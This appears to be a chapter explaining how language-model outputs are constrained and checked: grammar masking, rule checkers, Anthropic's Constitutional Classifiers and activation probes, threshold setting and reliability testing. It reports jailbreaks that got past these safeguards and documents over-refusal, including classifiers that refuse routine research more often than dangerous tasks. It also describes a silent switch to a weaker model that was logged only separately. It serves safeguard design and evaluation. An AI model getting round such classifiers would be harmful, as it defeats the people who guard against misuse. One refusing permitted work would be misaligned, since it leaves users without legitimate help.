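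α could therefore serve as a warning signal that takes little computation. In the example, α is 1 at the first token but falls to about 0.01 where the mask blocks the condition. A system could record α at every step and use its fallback when the value is very low. Developers can also raise α by describing the format in the prompt. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* proposes letting the model write an unconstrained draft first, then applying the mask with the draft in context, which uses extra tokens.

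### Sampling valid texts in the model's own proportions

Park and colleagues propose grammar-aligned decoding, which is meant to sample valid texts in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. Doing this exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is impractical for a large network.

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards invalid texts. In the example, 9.9% of attempts are valid, so getting a valid text takes about ten attempts on average. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that the number of attempts has no guaranteed limit.

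Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, begins with ordinary masking and improves as it draws more texts. It keeps an upper bound on h for each beginning, initially 1, and lowers the bound by the probability of the tokens it had to mask. Suppose A and B each have only one valid ending. After one draw that begins with A, the bound for A falls to 0.01, and the probability that the next draw begins with A is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.1), about 8%. After a draw that begins with B, this probability settles at the correct 9%. But the first text is no better than one from ordinary masking, and each patient's record creates a new prompt with new probabilities, so the clinic would have to discard several practice draws before every order.

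Özgü and colleagues, who designed a competing method, timed ASAp on 14 small grammars. It took 16.6 seconds per text on average, compared with 3.0 for masking. Its texts were also further from the correct distribution than masking's on 11 of the 14 grammars, because 100 draws were too few for it to converge. With a full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to generate one text.

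Their own method, SHIM, trains a small model to estimate h. They let the language model write 1,000 texts without a mask and labelled each by whether it parsed. The small model learns to predict that label from the parser's position and the next token, and SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the prediction. On the 14 grammars, this brought the distribution four to five times closer to the correct one on average, and it never took more than 1.25 times as long as masking. Results on four database questions were mixed, and masking remained best on one. Since the mask still applies, an error in the small model can change which valid text the language model writes but cannot make it write invalid text.

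Parys and colleagues instead made rejection sampling more efficient. After each attempt, their method, CARS, uses the parser to list the forbidden tokens at every position in the text, and later attempts avoid all of them. Every text it accepts, including the first, follows the correct distribution. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on turning 1,034 questions into database queries.

| Method | Queries with the right result | Attempts per question |
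|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |

Preserving the model's proportions improved the result by about five percentage points here, but this advantage depends on the model writing valid text fairly often. In a harder task, writing test files for database software, no exact method obtained 100 valid files from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts when the prompt included the grammar. A system with a deadline therefore needs a fallback after a few failed attempts. If the fallback is masking, it reintroduces the distortion in the cases where the model rarely writes valid text.

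*GrammarRL* (2026) changes the model instead of the sampling. It applies reinforcement learning with the mask on and rewards complete texts, so training can account for how each early token affects the rest of the text.

Diffusion language models allow a different exact method because they fill in many positions of a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) covers formats that can be checked by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The 28 dosing orders are one such format. The algorithm draws the automaton's state at the middle of the text, given its states at the two ends, then repeats this within each half and keeps halving until only single tokens remain. Each draw is from a finite list whose probabilities the algorithm can add up, so the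 result exactly follows the model's prediction for that round, restricted to valid texts. Parys and colleagues explain that left-to-right models do not allow this method because they do not supply the total probability of all valid continuations.

### What masking costs in time and accuracy

Two studies from 2026 report very different figures for the delay. Verma found that requiring JSON slowed generation, measured in tokens per second, by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 on version 0.23 of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. With eight requests at a time, for example, Qwen3-8B's speed fell from 1,155 tokens per second to 908. *When Correct Isn't Usable*, by Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, reports factors of 3.6 to 8.2.

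These results are compatible because they come from different measurements. Galeone and colleagues compared the time for a whole response with the time for a response generated without format instructions, so their ratio also includes any change in answer length. If each token took 1.27 times as long, answers 2.8 to 6.5 times as long would account for the whole difference.

The masking software may also contribute. For JSON schemas and the vocabulary of Llama 3, Li and colleagues found that computing one mask took 26 milliseconds with the tool XGrammar and 0.07 milliseconds with LLGuidance. If a model needs 10 milliseconds per token and has to wait for each mask, XGrammar would make generation take 3.6 times as long, while LLGuidance would add less than 1%. Verma suggests that vLLM largely hides the delay by preparing masks while the model is computing, but did not measure this directly.

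Li and colleagues' own method, parser stack classification, reduces the time to about 0.002 milliseconds. A parser keeps its unfinished brackets and fields in a list called a stack. The method works out in advance which stacks would accept each token and merges these conditions into one small machine. During generation, the machine reads the stack once and returns a precomputed mask. The preparation took about 28 seconds for an average JSON schema, but 78 minutes and 255 gibibytes of memory for a database language. If a dosing grammar took as long as the average schema, the clinic would need about 19 minutes, once, to prepare a grammar for each allowance from 0 to 40 units.

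The accuracy losses vary far more than the speeds on vLLM. Both studies used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Verma reported the share of correct answers, while Galeone and colleagues counted a correct answer only if it was also in valid JSON.

| Study | Model | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced by masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Qwen3-8B | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Verma | gpt-oss-20b | 79.5% | 75.1% |
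| Verma | Llama-3.1-8B | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| Galeone and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | 44.4% | 52.5% |
| Galeone and colleagues | Gemma 2-9B | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| Galeone and colleagues | Qwen 2.5-7B | 74.3% | 32.8% |

In Verma's comparison, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the mask, the loss ranges from 1.2 to 25.3 points depending on the model. Galeone and colleagues gave no format instructions in the prompt for their masked runs, so the mask had to force the models into a format they had not been asked for, which is when distortion is likely to be greatest. Gemma's score of zero without a mask is also misleading, because the model answered 88.4% of the problems correctly but wrapped every response in code-block markers, which a short program could have removed. Galeone and colleagues were also testing their own rival product, which rewrites the prompt automatically and reached 84%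 to 87% on the three models without a mask.

Masking can also improve accuracy. Li and colleagues asked very small models to turn instructions into JSON that matched a schema. Enforcing the schema raised exact matches from 28.3% to 56.6% for a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, and from 55.6% to 68.7% for a Llama model with one billion. Much of the difficulty in that task was getting the format right, whereas in the maths problems it was finding the answer. The dosing assistant has to get both the format and the dose right, so its developers would have to compare the doses it orders with and without the mask on their own model.

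### Checking free text against rules

The advice to the patient has no fixed format, but the clinic may have exact rules about what it can tell her. A rule checker translates a finished message into logical statements and tests them against those rules. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells one called Automated Reasoning checks.

According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the service turns a document the customer uploads, such as a handbook, into variables and if-then rules. For each message, several language models translate the user's question and the answer into values for those variables. A solver, a program that determines whether logical statements can all be true together, then compares the values with the rules. It returns VALID if the answer follows from the rules, INVALID if it contradicts them, and SATISFIABLE if it could be true or false depending on facts not given.

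Suppose the clinic's rule is that a patient may wait until morning if she has vomited fewer than two times. Otherwise, she must call now. She writes, "I've been sick twice since lunch. Can this wait?", and the assistant drafts, "Yes, call us in the morning." A correct translation records that she has vomited twice and that the answer allows her to wait. The solver finds that this contradicts the rule and returns INVALID. But in American English "sick" usually means unwell. If the translation records no vomiting, the solver correctly proves that the answer follows the rule for a patient who has not vomited, and returns VALID.

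The proof therefore covers only the solver's step. AWS says in its documentation that the translation may contain errors and that the validation is sound if the translation is correct. It was less careful in its launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), where it promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses follow the rules.

To catch mistranslations, the service measures how many of its language models agree. A customer can set the share that must agree, and the service marks a message as ambiguous when too few do. A higher threshold causes more messages to be marked ambiguous, including good ones. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because models trained on similar text can all misread "sick" in the same way.

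Amazon has published one accuracy figure for the whole process. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the service marked an answer VALID on a benchmark of conditional questions, it was right more than 99% of the time. The test is Amazon's own, and the figure does not measure how many correct answers the service failed to validate.

The share of VALID results that are correct also depends on how many of the answers were wrong to begin with. If a checker validates half of all correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, 99.8% of its VALID results are correct when 10% of the answers are wrong, but only 85% are correct when 90% are wrong. Either way, a system that released only validated answers would block half of the correct ones.

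A VALID result also covers only the statements that the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example of a claim that a student may hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note, which the service might validate if no variable records whether the note is genuine. Similarly, the clinic's rule about vomiting would not catch advice to "wait until morning and double tonight's dose". The service lists the parts it could not translate, and the customer's software must check that list before releasing the message. Even a complete list of rules would miss a discouraging remark like "shakiness usually passes", which makes no claim that the rules forbid.

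AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists further limits. The service only reports its findings, so the customer's software must do any blocking. It does not protect against malicious instructions hidden in the text, and encoded passages can cause it to skip the whole submission. It works only in American English and only on complete responses.

Language models also write the rules, but a person can review them once before the service goes live. Nobody reviews the translation of each new message this way, so the translation error rate has to be measured on examples, as with a learned classifier.

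Output that is already structured doesn't need translation. Buliani and colleagues describe a separate Amazon product that checks each action an AI agent tries to take, such as a refund, against rules written in a formal language called Cedar. It blocks any action that no rule permits, and rules that forbid an action always override rules that permit it. The dispensing order could go through this kind of check because its two doses are already numbers in named fields.

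## Building a learned safety classifier and setting its threshold

Catching remarks like "shakiness usually passes", which no written rule forbids, requires a learned safety classifier. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, has published an unusually full account of how to build one. Its Constitutional Classifiers guard against help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and they have to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. A clinic's classifier would face fewer determined attackers, but its developers could build it in much the same way.

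### From written rules to labelled examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. Some rules describe content to block, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals, and others describe content to allow, such as school chemistry or the uses of common medicines. For the dosing assistant, a blocking rule might cover "advice to wait despite chest pain" and an allowing rule "why a missed meal causes shakiness". These rules can be far vaguer than the formulas a constraint layer needs, because a language model only has to write examples from them.

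A model without safety training writes prompts for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise carry the wrong label. Software then creates more examples by translating the originals, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, keeping the original labels. Sharma and colleagues also add a large pool of harmless prompts from contractors and attacks invented by a language model. They advise checking that each invented attack draws a harmful answer from an unguarded model, since poor examples can make the classifier worse.

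The rules defining allowed content are needed because a classifier trained on chemistry only in harmful examples could learn to block harmless chemistry too. Sharma and colleagues call these rules essential for limiting needless refusals. In their tests, larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting generally raised the share of attacks caught at a fixed rate of false blocks.

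### A score for every token

The 2025 system has two classifiers. The input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers. The output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it, so users can read the answer as it appears. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if this probability exceeds the threshold.

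The training labels apply only to whole answers. With y = 1 for a harmful answer of T tokens and y = 0 for a harmless one, training minimises

L = λ·L_NTP + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ), for t = 1 to T

Here pₜ is the score after t tokens. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) equals −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes produce the largest loss. L_NTP, the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, limits overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

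The system can't take back text it has already shown, and it ends the answer as soon as one score exceeds the threshold. Whether an answer is stopped therefore depends on the highest score so far. Training on that maximum alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects the weights. Over the first three quarters of training, Sharma and colleagues shift gradually from each token's own score to the running maximum.

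Some harmful text can still reach the user before the score crosses the threshold. To measure this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to attacks. When the output classifier blocked an answer, they cut it at the token where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases (1.17% of the total), the part already shown was harmful.

### Results of the 2025 system

The best-known results come from two versions of the system. The first was a prototype that 183 active participants attacked for an estimated 4,720 hours in a paid bug-bounty programme. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for it to be usable as a product.

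For the later version, which covered chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues searched for the pair of thresholds for the two classifiers that caught the most attacks within set limits on false blocks. The pair could add no more than 0.5 percentage points of false blocks on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The limits were looser for two other sets of harmless prompts.

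Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a test on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The success rate was 86% against the model alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The researchers had kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training, so 86% is not the success rate of jailbreaks in general. On 5,000 conversations sampled from real traffic, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference of 19 conversations that was not statistically significant.

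The classifiers increased computation by an estimated 23.7%. Most of the increase came from the input classifier, because the average prompt was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer only 607.

Anthropic then opened a chemical-weapons version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight forbidden questions. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

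### Judging the answer together with the prompt

A classifier that sees only the answer has to give "Yes, that can wait until morning" the same score whether the question was about ordering new needles, where the answer is harmless, or about chest pain, where it is dangerous. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit this weakness, and replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It judges the prompt first, then judges the answer in light of the prompt as the answer is generated.

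Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to a system with separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. A vulnerability was high-risk if the attack drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and those answers were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to process the answers as well as the prompts.

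### A cheap first stage

Most exchanges are obviously harmless and don't need a large classifier. Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the main one, with about a third of its size and compute. The smaller classifier screens every exchange and passes on the roughly 10% that look suspicious. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Together with newer models and faster software, this cascade cut compute to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used.

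The first stage escalates exchanges to the main classifier instead of blocking them, so users don't notice its false alarms. But the harmful exchanges it misses never reach the main classifier. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the main classifier blocks 97% of those, the system catches 95%. Even a perfect main classifier would raise that only to 98%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test sets.

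### A probe on the model's own activations

The first stage can be cheaper still if it reuses work the guarded model has already done. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability:

pₜ = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ contains the activations at token t, W holds one learned weight for each of them, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the logit z, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%.

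Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving in computation with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

A probe that acted on single tokens would raise too many false alarms. If one token in 100,000 received a high score by accident, the probe would wrongly end 0.6% of harmless 600-token answers. During training, the probe therefore averages the logits of the last 16 tokens before applying σ. If one token has a logit of 8 and the other fifteen have −4, that token alone gives a probability of 99.97%, but the average is −3.25, which gives 3.7%. Harmful passages tend to produce high logits for many tokens in a row, so their average stays high.

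Averaging the logits delays detection. With a 16-token window, if the logits jump from −4 to 2 when harmful content begins, the average does not rise above zero until the eleventh harmful token. Cunningham and colleagues tried several window lengths and got the best results at around 16 tokens, with worse results for much shorter or longer windows. In the running system, they use an exponential moving average, which stores one number and updates it at each token instead of storing the previous 16 logits.

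Training also has to allow for harmful exchanges that begin harmlessly. Because the whole exchange is labeled "harmful", an ordinary loss would push the probe to raise its score from the first word. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ/τ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged logit and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights differ. If the average is −3 during the opening and 3 during the harmful part, each opening token gets 0.25% of the weight of a token in the harmful part. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts most of the penalty on the highest-scoring tokens, which are the ones that would cause a false block.

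On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the best probe let 1.4% of attacks succeed. It outperformed the smaller separate classifier and nearly matched the larger one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the larger classifier also made different mistakes. Their scores were less correlated than those of the two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with the larger classifier caught more attacks than using either alone.

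The final system runs the probe on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. It then bases its decision on the combined logit 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier. A probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −4 give −0.7, or a probability of 33%, so a strongly negative classifier logit can outweigh a moderately positive probe logit. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its final output.

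The table compares the four systems. Computation is relative to the system with separate classifiers.

| System | Computation | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
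| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model. Anthropic measured the refusal rate on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The classifiers ran in a shadow deployment, scoring this traffic without affecting the product, and the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic.

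The saving in computation is the clearest result. The ranking by vulnerabilities is much less certain because it depends on only a few discoveries, and the guarded models, the prizes and half of the questions changed between campaigns.

Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but the two figures come from different models, rules and samples. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system refuses about a third less traffic than that version and slightly more than the two intermediate designs.

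### How a threshold trades misses for false blocks

Lowering the threshold makes a classifier miss fewer harmful exchanges but block more harmless ones. Suppose a system handles 10 million exchanges in a day, of which 100 are harmful. At a threshold that catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones, it misses 5 harmful exchanges and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. The table adds two other possible thresholds for the same classifier.

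| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges blocked | Misses | False blocks | Harmful share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 0.5% | 1 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.05% | 5 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| High | 80% | 0.005% | 20 | 500 | 13.8% |

At the middle setting, fewer than 2% of the blocked exchanges are harmful, even though the classifier is right about 99.95% of the harmless ones. The cause is the base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful, which is 1 in 100,000 here. With base rate π, catch rate r and false-block rate f, the harmful share of all blocks is

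πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In the clinic's earlier example, 10 of every 1,000 draft messages were bad. At that base rate, about 95% of the messages the same classifier blocked would be bad, so a nurse who checked every blocked message would find nearly all of them worth the time. But in the first case, a company that automatically suspended everyone whose exchange was blocked would suspend about 5,000 innocent users.

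The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Moving from the high to the middle setting prevents 15 misses but adds 4,500 false blocks, or 300 per miss prevented. Moving from the middle to the low setting prevents 4 more misses but adds 45,000 false blocks, or 11,250 per miss prevented. If one miss does as much damage as 999 false blocks, the middle setting is the best of the three. If a miss could lead to a biological attack, even the low setting may be too lenient.

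The same reasoning gives a rule for a single exchange. If a miss costs C_m, a false block costs C_f, and the exchange has probability p of being harmful, blocking is better when p·C_m exceeds (1 − p)·C_f. That means blocking whenever

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If letting a harmful exchange through is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the system should block anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. But a classifier's raw score is rarely the true probability. If half of its training examples were harmful, a score of 0.99 means a 99% chance of harm only when half of all exchanges are harmful. In real traffic, where only 1 in 100,000 is harmful, the same score means a chance of about 0.1%, so a threshold of 0.99 is about right.

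This conversion assumes that real exchanges resemble the training examples, but attackers try to make theirs different. That is a good reason to choose thresholds as Sharma and Cunningham did, by fixing an acceptable rate of false blocks on real conversations and then measuring how many known attacks the classifier catches.

### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic chose a very different threshold for Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model released in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes classifiers that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. These classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but by most requests about biology and chemistry. The 5% figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges,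 but it allows for far more blocking.

The company made these false blocks less disruptive by changing the fallback. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and users received its answer with a notice. This suits questions that a weaker model can answer well, but it can mislead anyone who assumes every answer came from Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log entry that evaluators had to look for. Developers who used the model through its programming interface received a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

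Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for deliberately blocking requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers' boundary reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic set a larger margin for Fable 5 than for any of its earlier models.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the margin for biology. To do this, it rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now usually reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, and Anthropic advises against using Fable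 5 for professional biology research.

The 85% figure doesn't measure misses. Anthropic reports verifying that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, which is less informative than a miss rate. Raising the threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have increased misses. Retraining can reduce false blocks without increasing misses, because it can make the classifier better at distinguishing requests it should block from those it should allow. Something similar may have happened with the cybersecurity classifiers for the later Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that they have a wider safety margin and still produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

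### Independent tests of open classifiers

Developers who can't train their own classifier can download one. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, an August 2026 study by LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested six such classifiers on 33 dangerous tasks written by red-teamers and 40 routine research tasks. Each classifier judged every task three times, and the study used the majority verdict. The table shows four of the six classifiers.

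| Classifier | Dangerous tasks caught | Routine tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest threshold | 24% | more than half |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Llama Guard 4 had the best overall score, with 58% of its verdicts correct. A program that let everything through would have scored 55%, because 40 of the 73 tasks were harmless. Llama Guard 4 gave its weapons category as the reason for refusing 34 times on routine research and only 3 times on dangerous tasks. Tasks that named a well-known disease, such as malaria or Ebola, were among those the classifiers refused most often, even when the work was a diagnostic test.

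Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, returns a score and leaves the threshold to the user. LatchBio tested it on 73 tasks, some dangerous and some harmless, and found that no threshold helped. The relevant measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous task scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, a coin toss has 0.5, and Shieldstral had 0.41. LatchBio concludes that the classifier ranks the tasks backwards, but with so few tasks, chance could also produce an AUC of 0.41. Either way, changing the threshold can't fix the ranking, because a threshold only divides it in two.

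The test was hard for these classifiers because most were trained in general safety, not biology, and the dangerous tasks hid their purpose in technical details. It does not show how they would handle obvious requests, and it covers only classifiers that judge the prompt, which are one part of a complete system. But complete systems had a similar problem in LatchBio's earlier tests, where the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine scientific requests more often than dangerous ones. A clinic should therefore test any ready-made classifier on its own messages before relying on it.

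### What retraining fixes and what to check afterwards

Retraining works well against mistakes that developers can turn into training examples. Shortly after Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon reported a way around its cybersecurity classifiers. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for almost three weeks. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging than the previous one did.

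Retraining a classifier can't help it distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who sends the same request. Anthropic therefore gives selected researchers access without the biology safeguards, so the decision depends on who is asking rather than on the text of the request.

Old test results may no longer hold after a classifier is retrained. Sharma and colleagues recommend keeping a set of regression tests, because a new version can look better overall but have become especially vulnerable to one kind of attack. Developers also need to break down false blocks by subject. In the 2025 system, refusals rose slightly across all traffic but more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

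The threshold needs resetting too, because a score of 0.9 from the new classifier may not mean what it meant before. Developers should also retrain and retest a probe whenever they update the model it guards, even if the rules have stayed the same, because its weights were fitted to the old model's activations.

Faults in the surrounding software can let harmful output through even when the classifier flags it. During the 2025 bug bounty, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report appear to contain a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues also found that software bugs can act as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

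Developers also have to check that the classifier is running everywhere it should. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received no record of flagged exchanges. Anthropic later had another model search the transcripts, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming.

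If the classifier checks a share c of harmful exchanges and misses a share m of those, the overall miss rate is (1 − c) + cm. If 1% of harmful exchanges bypass the classifier, the overall miss rate rises from 5% to about 6% when m is 5%, and from 0.1% to about 1.1% when m is 0.1%. The same gap in coverage therefore increases the miss rate by a larger factor when the classifier misses less.

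## How much tests and theory say about a classifier's failure rate

A claim that a classifier has a 0.1% miss rate is unproven until someone tests it, and the number of test cases limits how low a rate the test can establish. Some theorists argue that certain classifiers must fail however well developers train them. Both test results and theorems rest on assumptions that a real system may not meet.

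### What a clean test can show

At 95% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson bound for a clean test record simplifies to an easy rule. A classifier that misses a share p of harmful messages catches n independently chosen ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Increasing the number of clean trials from 300 to 3,000 therefore lowers the bound from about 1% to about 0.1%. A single miss in n trials raises it from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

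The same rule applies to false blocks. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screen for AI agents that design genetic material. The screen refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, which gives an upper bound of 1.03% on its false-block rate if the plans are independent. A bound below 1% would have required 299 plans with no refusals. In a smaller comparison, the screen refused none of five legitimate plans, while a leading AI model refused two. That comparison is very weak evidence, because five trials without a refusal only put the rate below 45%.

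In aviation and other life-critical uses, engineers have aimed for failure probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion per mission. By the 3/n rule, establishing a rate of one in a billion takes about 3 billion trials without a failure. Butler and Finelli calculate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if a real-time system fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, testers would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

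Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. The dosing assistant is closer to this case. At a tenth of a second per message, 3 billion trials would take nine and a half years on one computer, or three and a half days on 1,000.

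Someone also has to check whether each answer was right. At one minute per message, a nurse would need 25,000 working years to grade 3 billion messages. A computer can grade dose totals almost instantly because the dose limit is a formula. Developers use a classifier when they have no such formula, so the outputs that most need a long test also take the longest to grade.

Testers can save work by testing only harmful messages. Suppose the target is one miss per billion total messages, and one message in 100,000 is harmful. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 harmful messages then meets the target, and testers can establish that rate with 30,000 harmful test messages if the classifier misses none of them. But this works only while harmful messages stay that rare, and attackers can send as many as they like.

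Another shortcut is to run two classifiers and multiply their miss rates. If each misses 1 harmful message in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same message once in a million. Testing each classifier takes 3,000 harmful messages with no misses. Butler and Finelli rejected this reasoning for separately written programs because no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low rates. If the second classifier misses a tenth of the messages that the first one misses, the joint rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

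Retraining a classifier resets its count of failure-free tests to zero. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the program for a long time without a failure. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In the paper's data from a command and control system, 12 times as much testing multiplied the estimated time to the next failure by less than four.

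### Choosing a threshold with conformal risk control

Developers also have to choose the threshold, and they can use test cases for that too. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate on the next harmful message at or below a target α. It needs n labelled harmful messages, called calibration cases, and picks the highest threshold at which

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

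With 999 calibration cases and a target of 1%, the left side is (misses + 1)/1,000, so the developer lowers the threshold until the classifier misses at most 9 of the cases.

The extra 1 stands for the next harmful message, which the formula counts as a miss in advance. Someone who could see all 1,000 messages, including the next one, could set the highest threshold that misses at most 10 of them. If the messages come in random order, each is equally likely to be last, so the chance that this threshold misses the last one is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The developer's threshold misses at most 9 of the earlier messages, and so at most 10 of all 1,000, which means it is never higher than this one. Its chance of missing the next message is therefore also at most 1%.

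That 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. When the threshold allows exactly 9 misses, the true miss rate is above 1% for about 46% of possible sets and above 1.6% for about 5%. A developer who wants at most a 5% chance of exceeding 1%, as in the statistical guarantee with α and δ, can allow only 4 misses in 999.

With n harmful cases, the method cannot reach a target below 1/(n + 1), so a target of one in a billion would again require about a billion such cases. It also controls only misses, so developers still have to measure the false-block rate at the same threshold.

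### When the next inputs differ from the test cases

Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure describes a program in a particular environment, and that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the program receives in use. They knew of no way to convert a figure from one environment to another.

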